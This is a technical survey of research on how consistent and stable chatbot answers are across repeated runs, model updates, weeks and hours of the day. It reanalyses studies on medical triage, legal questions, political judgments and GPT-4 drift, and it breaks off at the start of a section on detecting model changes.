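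The number of brands in a chatbot's answer is steadier in some cases than in others. If mentions of brands were independent rare events, the number of brands per answer would have a variance about equal to its mean. Across the 250 questions Żatuchin analysed, the variance between runs was only 17% to 31% of the mean, depending on the model, although the study tracked just 50 brands, which limits how much the count can vary. For Gemini's answers to a question about Valentine's gifts, the variance was 94% of the mean. Those answers named about 12 brands on average, so lists of nine and 15 would both be ordinary.

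A shopper loses little if a chatbot replaces one good brand with another when it repeats an answer. Variation matters more in a list of warning signs that should send a patient to hospital, because leaving one out can change what the patient does.

### Whether newer models repeat themselves more

The best evidence comes from a single task, advising people on what care to seek. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models through an API between January 2025 and January 2026. They gave each model 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online and asked it to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They ran each description ten times at a temperature of 1. The table shows the agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, for some of the models.

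| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | – |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 0.97 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Agreement between repeated answers fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, rose to its highest with GPT-4.5, dropped again with GPT-5 and then recovered. In all three GPT-5 generations, the model was less consistent with reasoning than without it. These are only three comparisons, but the result fits the earlier point that hidden reasoning gives two runs more places to diverge.

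A more capable model can be less consistent because it gives more kinds of advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong in all ten runs on 22 of the 45 cases and gave both right and wrong answers on only five. o4-mini-high, a later reasoning model, was always wrong on four cases but gave both right and wrong answers on 20. All the models tended to recommend too much care, and several almost never recommended self-care, which left less room for their answers to differ between runs.

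Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2026 study with 45 cases, tested a prompt that told the model to question its first interpretation. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 correctly identified cases that needed only self-care from 0% to 39%, but reduced the number of correct runs on the two emergencies from 20 out of 20 to 16.

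Two of the studies above found improvement. The laboratory ranges GPT-4o gave varied much less than those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ChatGPT's consistency on true-or-false claims rose from 80.2% to 86.8% in a year. But kappa changed so much between neighbouring versions in the triage test that these results don't justify assuming the next version will be more consistent on another task. Anyone who relies on repeatable advice has to measure consistency again for each version and level of reasoning.

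### Disagreement on borderline questions

If a chatbot's answers to a question split evenly, the question is borderline for that chatbot by definition. To learn whether disagreement is more common on questions that people find difficult, researchers need a rating from outside the model. For the RAND questions, 13 mental health clinicians had already rated how risky a direct answer to each would be. The table uses the same published counts to show the share of pairs of runs that disagreed at each risk level.

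| Clinicians' risk rating | Number of questions | API | Chat products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Low | 5 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Medium | 10 | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| High | 5 | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Very high | 6 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Disagreement peaked on high-risk questions, one step below the top of the scale. The chat products answered nearly all the harmless questions and declined nearly all the most dangerous ones, but they were much less consistent in between, where a factual answer might inform one person and harm another. There were only five high-risk questions, so a different five could move the peak. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a similar pattern for accuracy, with chatbots matching clinical judgements fairly well at the extremes of risk and failing at intermediate levels.

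The legal results show that models do not necessarily give unstable answers to questions that divide judges. Judges had disagreed on all 500 cases, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine in ten of them. The models also differed in which cases they answered inconsistently. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between the models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. A list of the questions that one model answers inconsistently would therefore miss most of those that another does.

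### Whether disagreement reveals error

In the true-or-false test, inconsistent answers were a sign that ChatGPT was more likely to be wrong. The published totals for 2025 imply that when all ten of its answers to a hypothesis agreed, they were right 84% of the time. When its answers to a hypothesis were mixed, ChatGPT was right in only about 54% of runs, barely better than guessing.

ChatGPT was wrong in about 20% of all runs. Hypotheses it got wrong every time account for 13.9 percentage points of that, or roughly 70% of its wrong answers, so repeating the question would have exposed only a minority of the errors.

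The pattern is similar for health questions. In the first round of the test by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT gave clinically unacceptable answers to 18 of the 150 questions. The agreement figures for the two rounds imply that it gave unacceptable answers to about 15 of those 18 again ten days later. Grok did so for about 28 of its 39. A patient who received an unacceptable answer and asked again to check it would usually have received another unacceptable answer.

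Some systems are almost always wrong in the same direction. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, used the API to give GPT-4o mini six urgent scenarios in Japanese, with varied patient backgrounds. On average, 44% to 46% of runs gave the most common recommendation at a temperature of 1, compared with 91% to 93% at zero. At both settings, at least 99.7% of answers recommended action that was too mild. For a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement, the most common recommendation at temperature zero was self-care.

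Harada told the model to respond as a layperson, not a clinician, so the test probably exaggerates how badly the model would advise a patient who asked it directly. The test does show that changing a model's settings can double the agreement between its repeated answers while leaving its advice just as unsafe.

In the legal test, the most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was not the most accurate. It agreed with the real court 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe Claude and GPT-4o as slightly better than chance, with a margin of error of about one point based on 10,000 calls per model. Those calls were 20 runs on each of 500 cases, and repeated runs on the same case are not independent. Based on 500 cases, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three models can be clearly distinguished from a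 coin toss.

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Kopka and colleagues tried this with the ten runs of each symptom description, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. If a model is wrong in most runs, a majority vote makes it wrong every time. Taking the most urgent of the ten answers lowered accuracy by 6 points, because the models already recommended too much care. Taking the least urgent raised it by 4 points.

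Always choosing the least urgent answer scores well mainly because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. GPT-5 underrated the urgency of one of them in two of ten runs without reasoning and three of ten with it. The other runs gave the right advice, but a service using this rule would have told that patient not to go to the emergency room.

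## How far answers move over days, weeks and months

If the provider doesn't change the system, a user who repeats a question after a month will usually see only slightly more variation than one who repeats it the next day. Most of the larger shifts researchers have recorded were sudden. Some lasted, and others ended within a week. The researchers' own software probably caused a few of them.

### Two snapshots of GPT-4

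*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made drift widely known but is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 0.1. OpenAI offered both snapshots at the same time under their own dates, so the study compared versions that were openly different. It shows how much an update can change, but not how a system behaves between updates.

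The table gives some of the results from the revised paper of October 2023, in percent.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number: correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Opinion survey: gave an opinion | 97.6 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Code: passed the tests as returned | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
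| Code: passed once stripped of extra text | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| US medical exam: correct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |

The prime numbers attracted the most attention. The fall looked even worse in the first version of the paper, in which GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) scores zero. When they gave the models 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. The models' default guess had changed,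 and on the original test GPT-4's change looked like a loss of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Its capabilities come from a long and expensive first stage of training, which the provider does not repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on later fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly. An update can therefore stop a model from using an ability it still has.

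The fall from 84% to 51% comes from the revised paper, which added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on primes still fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but its accuracy on composites rose from 70.4% to 99.8%. In June it called almost 99% of all the numbers composite. Because the test was split evenly between primes and composites, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

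The March score is also less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that labeled those numbers composite and everything else prime would get 67% of the composites and all of the primes right, which is close to GPT-4's result. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed this shortcut by leaving out numbers with factors below 30.

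When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March model listed the primes it needed to divide by, wrote that none of them divided the number, and correctly answered that it was prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model never did the divisions.

The counting task is better evidence that GPT-4 lost something useful. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, and the models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. In March, GPT-4 scored 27.0% with a plain question and 83.6% when also told to think step by step, so writing out the steps helped. In June the scores were 32.0% and 35.2%. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4 had begun to answer without writing out the steps, and its average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Its accuracy on the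 plain question had not fallen, which supports the distinction between capability and behaviour. But a user who kept sending the prompt that worked in March got much worse answers in June.

Several of the other changes were in format. The June models wrapped their code in formatting marks, so it failed when the researchers ran it as returned. GPT-4's code was better than before once they removed the marks. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It did so 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had started to capitalise the first letter. A person would hardly notice the capital letter, but it would break a program that accepts only "[yes]".

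The revision also compared the change between versions with the variation between repeated runs. GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27% of the opinion survey questions between March and June. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so most of the change between versions was drift. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's score moved by less than a point, although 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes were presumably chance, but anyone tracking only the score would have missed nearly all of them.

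The choice of tasks affects how much drift appears. Chen and colleagues note that ChatLog, an earlier project that automatically recorded ChatGPT's answers, found shifts mostly below 5% on common tests.

### Twelve models through an election season

Daily measurements can show when a change happened, which two snapshots cannot. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried twelve models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and varied the wording to make more than 12,000 prompts. They sent all the queries through APIs. They would have preferred to include chat products, but those limited the number of questions and would have required new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from influencing later ones.

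Eight of the models had no web access, so campaign news could not reach them. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding and measured its distance from the average of that model's answers to the same question over the whole period. A lasting change in the answers appears as a step in these distances. This method dates changes well, but the distances have no natural unit, and a clear step can reflect a small difference in phrasing. Before September 3, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender, saying that accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards, it typically apologized before declining for much the same reasons.

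One of the steps has a known cause. Cen and colleagues requested GPT-4o by its general name, and on October 2 or 3 OpenAI switched that name to a newer snapshot. A step appeared at that time in GPT-4o's answers and in no other model's, which is good evidence that the method detects real updates.

The step on September 3 is harder to explain, because several Claude and GPT models without web access changed on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI might both have adjusted their systems, perhaps to tighten election safeguards. Or the software the researchers used to send the questions might have changed. The study's details allow a rough test of both explanations.

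| Observation | If the providers changed something | If the study's software changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT models shifted together | Two companies acted on the same day | Expected |
| The researchers had pinned Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to snapshots | The change lay outside the published model version | Expected |
| The study switched to a different Perplexity model that day | Coincidence | Someone was editing the settings |
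| GPT-4o shifted without web search but not with it | Search results hid the change | Expected if only one part of the code changed |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro did not shift | Expected | The edit missed Gemini, or noise hid its effect |
| Predictions shifted, but facts about the election process did not | Fits new safeguards | Fits an edit to some questions, or answers too fixed to move |

The study's own software is the more likely cause. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4o, which were the same company's model accessed on the same day through different code. Gemini is the best evidence against this explanation, although its answers were noisy enough to hide a small step. Cen and colleagues leave the cause open, but they could probably have settled it by running the old and new code against one of the pinned Claude snapshots at the time.

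A sudden change in mid-October, seen only in the version of GPT-4o with web search, also looks like a product of the method. The researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens to save money, and unfinished answers became more common around that date. Another sudden change, on September 24, affected how the pinned version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about the campaign, and nobody has explained it.

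Between the steps, the answers fluctuated irregularly even at temperature zero, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's fluctuated the most. Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause, but the rounding effects of a busy server, described earlier, would produce similar fluctuations.

Changes in the researchers' methods also complicate the results of AI Watchman, a system that checks how often models refuse to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which submitted 3,121 pages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek through their APIs about every two weeks. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, though OpenAI had not announced either change.

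Metaxa and Engler (2026) report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that the rise in abortion refusals had disappeared a week later. Metaxa helped to build AI Watchman. The two suggest that company policy may explain such changes, but accept that the data cannot prove this.

On August 15, in the middle of this period, Dai and colleagues started shortening and resending any text that a GPT model refused as too long. This should reduce refusals, so it doesn't obviously explain a rise, but it makes results from before and after that date harder to compare. The topic categories also average only about 60 pages, so a few extra refusals can look like a change of policy.

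### Thirty days in the chat products

The most relevant evidence for ordinary users comes from Vasilyev's daily test of political judgments, described earlier, which ran in the consumer apps from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The five configurations were Mistral's Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at its High and Max levels of reasoning effort. Besides the 40 presidential actions, each chatbot scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Every score came with a confidence rating and a short comment, and the dataset holds 16,500 judgments. Each day's second run immediately followed the first, so the study cannot show whether the time of day affects the answers.

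The table shows how far apart two scores for the same presidential action were on average, on the scale from −5 to +5.

| Answers compared | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, one day apart | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on the same day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.06 to 0.14 more than one day apart, except for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88, but 0.38 between the two Opus settings |

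After 25 days, the total difference was between 0.46 and 0.62 points for every configuration except Mistral. Waiting almost a month therefore changed a score less than switching chatbots did. Complete reversals were rare within a day. Two runs of a Claude model scored the same action with opposite signs less than 1% of the time, compared with almost 4% for Gemini.

The increase after one day can't be attributed to time, because the order of the actions also changed overnight. The size of the increase depended little on how far an action moved in the list, which suggests that the models were responding to the new prompt as a whole. If Vasilyev had shuffled the list before every run, or kept one order all month, the one-day figure would have measured the effect of a day passing.

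The increase from one day to 25 days avoids this problem, because the order differed for every pair of days. But it understates how far the scores moved, because independent sources of variation combine roughly as squares instead of simply adding up. Suppose a chatbot's answers differ by 0.45 points when they are one day apart and by 0.55 when they are 25 days apart. Drift alone would then account for a difference of about 0.32 points, the square root of 0.55² − 0.45². This is approximate, because the calculation assumes a normal distribution and the scores are whole numbers. A movement of a third of a point is still small on this scale. Some actions moved more than others, and the reforms moved less or not at all.

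### Three changes behind unchanged names

Vasilyev also found three occasions when something in the system behind the chat window had apparently changed. Each day the Claude models had to state their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Sonnet 5 normally answered January 2026, but from September 18 to 21 and again on September 23 and 24 it answered August 2026. On September 28 it gave both answers at different times of day.

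A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but Sonnet's other answers changed on the same days. Its comments were 16% longer, and it gave 4.6% of the presidential actions a score of zero, up from 2.1%. It also rated the reforms as less effective and less contested. On September 22, the one day in the middle of this period when it again gave January as its cutoff, its comment length and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal. Vasilyev takes these changes as a sign that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. It was not the new Sonnet 5.5, which gave a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared in the app.

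Mistral's change was larger and lasted. On September 27 the app's incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving users in stages to a new version of the app and does not state which model answers there.

| Mistral's answers | September 13 to 26 | September 27 to October 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of action scores, ignoring sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
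| Confidence in action scores (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Confidence in reform scores (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Length of comments on actions, in characters | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The new system was more cautious and more consistent, and its scores for the presidential actions were closer to those of the other chatbots. This doesn't show that its judgments were better, since there is no correct score to compare them with. Mistral moved its users in stages, so others probably saw the change on different dates.

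Opus 5 behaved unusually on only five days (September 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21), when its scores were much more neutral at both effort settings. The share of zeros rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at the High setting and from 2.5% to 14.3% at Max, and twice as many comments contained words such as "uncertain" or "contested". Confidence fell by about half a point. There were no other signs of a change, as the comments kept their usual length and Opus gave the same knowledge cutoff every day.

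The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause is unknown. The two Claude episodes only partly overlapped. On September 20, Opus answered normally while Sonnet gave the August cutoff, so a single change that started and ended at the same time for both models cannot explain both episodes.

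Vasilyev noticed all three changes only after the fact, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. For Sonnet and Mistral, the reported cutoff and the change in the app determine which days to compare, independently of the scores. The five Opus days have no such marker. Vasilyev picked them out because the answers looked different, so testing them for a difference would be circular. The paper's significance test instead compares all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with the 21 days from the release onwards. Eleven of the twelve measures still differed significantly. The release date comes from outside the data, but Vasilyev decided to split the month there after the episode was visible.

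These tests also treat each day as independent. If answers drift slowly, neighbouring days resemble each other, and almost any comparison of an early period with a later one will look more significant than it should. Sonnet's brief return to normal on September 22 is hard to reconcile with slow drift. Mistral's answers jumped on a single day, and on five of the paper's eight measures, the ranges of daily values before and after the jump did not overlap. The evidence of change is weakest for Opus, but its two effort settings offer some support. Vasilyev ran them separately, and their average scores rose and fell together over the month, with a correlation of 0.93.

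### Slow drift or a series of steps

A sudden change can look gradual when researchers average the differences between days by how far apart the days are. Mistral's action scores differed by 0.67 points when they were a day apart and by about 1.0 when they were 25 days apart, with a steady rise in between. The daily averages show that almost all of this rise came from the one step on September 27. The average difference grows with the interval because days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the step. Only one of the study's 29 pairs of consecutive days does, compared with 7 of the 23 pairs a week apart and all five pairs 25 days apart.

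In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new versions, so at least some of this drift is probably a series of small steps. The questions came from real changes in regulation, and the facts behind some of them may have changed during the study. A model with newer information could then give a different answer without having changed its political leaning.

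Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared GPT versions directly, using 4,000 answers, and also found the newer ones less left-leaning. Markus Pauly is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent. Cen and colleagues also report gradual drift, but the changes they examine closely are step changes and irregular fluctuations. The best estimate of how far answers move when nothing obvious has changed is still the small increase in Vasilyev's study, which covers one month and one subject.

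Short episodes are easy to miss. Tests on only the first and last days of the month would have shown Vasilyev that Mistral had changed, but not when, and would have missed both Claude episodes. Even weekly tests on Sundays would have missed the Opus episode, because Opus answered normally on that week's Sunday, September 20.

This is a problem for the evidence on health advice. Of the studies described so far, the long series all concern politics, while those on health and crises compare only two dates or cover a few days. Xiao and colleagues asked each question only once per round, so their results mix chance with the effect of any update in between, and RAND's two tests of questions about suicide used different models. Neither comparison could show whether a change was gradual or sudden, or whether people who asked during one particular week got different advice from everyone else. Researchers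 would have to ask the same questions several times on each of many dates to find out.

Once a provider withdraws a model, researchers can't collect missing answers from it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 4.3 in July with Grok 3 in February. The comparison depended on an archive of the February conversations because researchers could no longer query Grok 3.

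## Whether quality depends on the hour or the day of the week

Nobody has shown convincingly that chatbots give worse answers at busy times, though many users believe they do. Tschisgale and Wulff make the strongest claim for such an effect. They found daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o's answers to a physics question, but their own figures suggest that nearly all of the variation was chance. In a larger set of answers from spring 2026, accuracy was almost unrelated to when the answers were collected.

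### The suspicion and the denials

A developer complained in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is it normal that the same exact query would return wildly different* that API queries mostly went badly before about 4 p.m. Pacific time and improved in the evening, but the developer had kept few logs. Another member suggested watching OpenAI's fingerprint field for signs that the company secretly switches to a lightweight model when demand is high.

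*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) measured traffic to hosted open models and found the fewest requests between 6 and 8 a.m. and the most between 3 and 4 p.m., with sharper bursts on weekdays than at weekends. A provider whose servers are full can make users wait or use less computing power on each answer. Tschisgale and Wulff list some ways to reduce computing power, such as shortening the prompt, sending requests to a compressed model, or choosing tokens from a smaller vocabulary. They also note that providers can move requests between data centres and add servers as needed, which would weaken any daily cycle.

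Providers deny that they cut quality to save capacity. In its 2025 account of server faults, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces "model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". OpenAI staff have said much the same in online discussions, adding that heavy load can slow answers. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI research manager Ted Sanders wrote that the company never silently changes the models in its API, apart from one alias that it openly keeps updating, though this promise does not cover ChatGPT.

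Even if these denials are true, quality could fall at busy times by accident, for example through a routing fault like Anthropic's. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's account of how it investigated complaints about its programming tool Codex, reports slightly worse results on some older hardware, which the company then removed. If a provider relies more on such machines at peak hours, users will get slightly worse answers then.

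Heavy load on a server also changes the rounding errors described earlier, which changes some answers. But a quiet server makes rounding errors too, so there is no obvious reason for a busy one to be wrong more often.

Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code sessions found that the estimated amount of reasoning varied more from hour to hour after Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning in March 2026. It was lowest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. Laurenzo took this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. The evidence for rationing is weak, because Laurenzo had to estimate the length of reasoning that was no longer visible. The forum developer had found the same evening hours to be the best, but was using a different company's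 model.

### Six peaks from one physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff used a question from the German Physics Olympiad about running two light bulbs on two batteries. Only one of its four statements is correct, and a model earns 0.25 points for each statement it correctly selects or leaves out. The researchers sent the question to a fixed GPT-4o snapshot through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 1, ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The 6,930 answers scored 0.632 on average, and the scores showed no significant trend over the three months.

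To look for cycles, the researchers averaged each batch of ten answers and applied a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves and measures the power of each. They shuffled the series 1,000 times to destroy any real cycle, and counted a frequency as significant if its power was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Six frequencies met that threshold. According to the paper, they explain 20.3% of the variance in the averages. Together, the six waves make the score swing by 0.139, or about 14 points on a 100-point scale.

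The following check is not from the paper, but it uses only the paper's figures. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, which is a variance of 0.0676. Even if time made no difference at all, averages of ten answers would vary by chance, with a tenth of that variance:

0.260² ÷ 10 = 0.00676

The powers of the six peaks add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.00686 (0.00139 ÷ 0.203). Chance alone therefore accounts for 98% to 99% of the variance that the six cycles supposedly help to explain.

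A technical problem interrupted the queries for a day, and the researchers filled the nine missing time points with the overall average, which slightly lowers the total variance. Correcting for this raises the remainder to about 3%. However, a variance estimated from about 700 averages has a standard error of around 5%, so the remainder could easily be zero. A remainder of 3% would mean that the model's true average score typically moved by one to one and a half points out of 100. Given the uncertainty, the typical movement could be as large as about three points, so the data do not rule out a small real effect.

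The way the researchers selected and counted the peaks could make the cycles appear to explain 20% of the variance. The spectrum contains about 88 frequencies, and they tested each separately at the 5% level. In pure noise, four or five would pass on average. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time.

Adding up only the frequencies that passed also inflates their share of the variance, because they passed by having unusually high power. Under the paper's formula, a frequency in pure noise that only just passes counts for about 3% of the variance, so six of them would appear to explain about 18%, barely less than the reported 20.3%. The 14-point swing has the same weakness, since the researchers calculated it from the heights of the same six peaks.

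The paper's best argument is that the peaks fit a pattern. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce power at 21 and 28 hours, slightly to either side of 24, rather than at exactly 24. Rhythms that repeat two or three times a day should split in the same way. The table compares each peak with the nearest predicted period. The last column gives the distance between them in steps, where one step is the gap between neighbouring frequencies in the analysis.

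| Observed period | Power | Nearest predicted period | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 7 days | 0.1 |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 7 days | 0.9 |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 28.0 hours | 1.8 |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 21.0 hours | 0 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 8.4 hours | 7.5 |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 8.4 hours | 1.5 |

The 9.6-hour peak does not match any expected period. Tschisgale and Wulff link it to a twice-daily rhythm, for which they predict periods of 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but their formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours.

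The other five peaks lie within two steps of a predicted frequency. About 40% of all the frequencies tested are that close, so two or three of the six peaks would be expected to match by chance. Five matches is somewhat better than that, but the two slowest peaks are neighbours and share much of the same noise, and nobody fixed in advance how close a peak had to be to count as a match.

The paper also maps the average score for every combination of weekday and hour, and the daily pattern appears to differ between weekdays. But each of the map's 56 cells averages only about 125 answers, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst cells.

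### Other data on time of day

No study has repeated the physics experiment with other models or a local control. The closest thing to a replication is a check by Wang and colleagues, who recorded the time of 50,173 answers in their comparison of APIs and chat products. For each of the seven systems, they tested whether the hour or the weekday helped predict whether an answer was right, after accounting for the question and for whether it went through the API or the chat product.

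The hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variance and the weekday at most 0.04%. For answers scored as right or wrong, 0.11% means that hourly averages typically differ from the overall average by less than two percentage points. Even these differences may be noise, because splitting about 7,000 answers into 24 hourly groups will always produce some variation by chance.

This is better evidence than the physics study because it covers nine sets of questions and three providers. However, Wang and colleagues did not plan the collection around time of day, and they finished some sets within a day or two, so those sets provide little evidence about differences between days of the week. The check also pooled the API and the chat product, so an effect limited to the chat product would look smaller than it was. Most of the questions were short, and a cut in reasoning might harm long programming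 sessions more.

Two smaller tests also found no clear effect. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same machine-learning task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but its average results stayed fairly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation. The results fit the idea that load affects speed but not quality, although five days are too few to establish it.

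Kilimci, Başer Can and Tanalp (2026), in *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots*, put 25 yes-or-no questions about root canal treatment to two older versions of ChatGPT in the morning, afternoon and evening, using two accounts. GPT-4o's accuracy was between 82.9% and 85.4% in all three sessions. GPT-3.5 scored 81.4%, 88.9% and 82.2%. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 usable answers, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points and the study could have missed a substantial drop. Kilimci and colleagues also point out that local time in Turkey is a poor indicator of the load on servers used worldwide.

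An earlier public project, Daily-Bench, tested five models four times a day, which is the kind of schedule needed to answer this question. It stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

In December 2023, users who found GPT-4 lazy suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work before the holidays. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo different dates in the system prompt, and got shorter answers with a December date than with a May one. Others who tried the same test found no significant difference. The supposed cause was the date in the prompt rather than busy servers, but the story spread in a similar way, from a common complaint to a plausible mechanism and then to one striking result.

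### A test that could settle it

Tschisgale and Wulff propose comparing several providers with a model on a local machine that nobody else uses. If busy servers cause the cycles, the local model should not show them. It would also expose faults in the researchers' own software, such as a scheduled job that interferes with the queries at the same hour every day.

The test should include many questions, some of them long reasoning tasks, and put each one to every system at both busy and quiet times. Comparing only answers to the same question prevents a batch of hard questions at 3 p.m. from making that hour look worse. The test should run through both the API and the chat product for several complete weeks. It should also record how long each answer takes, because a slow response is a better sign of a busy server than the local time is.

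Researchers should decide which hours count as busy before collecting any data, then make one comparison instead of searching 88 frequencies for peaks. If answers vary as much as those to the physics question, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference would require about 2,650 answers from busy hours and as many from quiet ones. Tschisgale and Wulff collected more than that in total and have published their data, so anyone could run this simpler test on GPT-4o now, though it would cover only one question and one model.

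Existing monitors could supply some of the remaining evidence. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a public service that gives models coding tests every four hours and a short probe every hour. The service checks for sustained declines, so it would not detect a brief dip that recurs each day, but sorting its scores by hour could reveal one.

Providers could answer the question more directly, because they know how busy each server was and which model and settings produced each answer. If Anthropic published hourly scores from the continuous tests it has promised, alongside the server load, outsiders could examine data instead of relying on a denial, although they would still have to trust the company's figures.

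## How an outsider can detect that a model has changed

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary by chance, so an outsider has to compare batches of answers to detect a change in the model. A two-sample test checks whether recent answers come from the same distribution as a reference sample collected earlier. It requires a measure of the distance between the two batches and a way to judge whether that distance is larger than chance would produce.

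A permutation test can check whether the distance between the two batches of answers is larger than chance would likely produce. The tester pools the batches, splits the pool at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and measures the distance between those. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the distance gets when the grouping is random. If only four of the splits produce a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

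The tester sets the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. The test's power (its probability of detecting a real change) then depends on how much information the tester collects. Collecting more answers raises the power but costs more money. Some APIs return log probabilities with each answer, which makes a small batch far more informative, but most don't.

### Comparing whole answers

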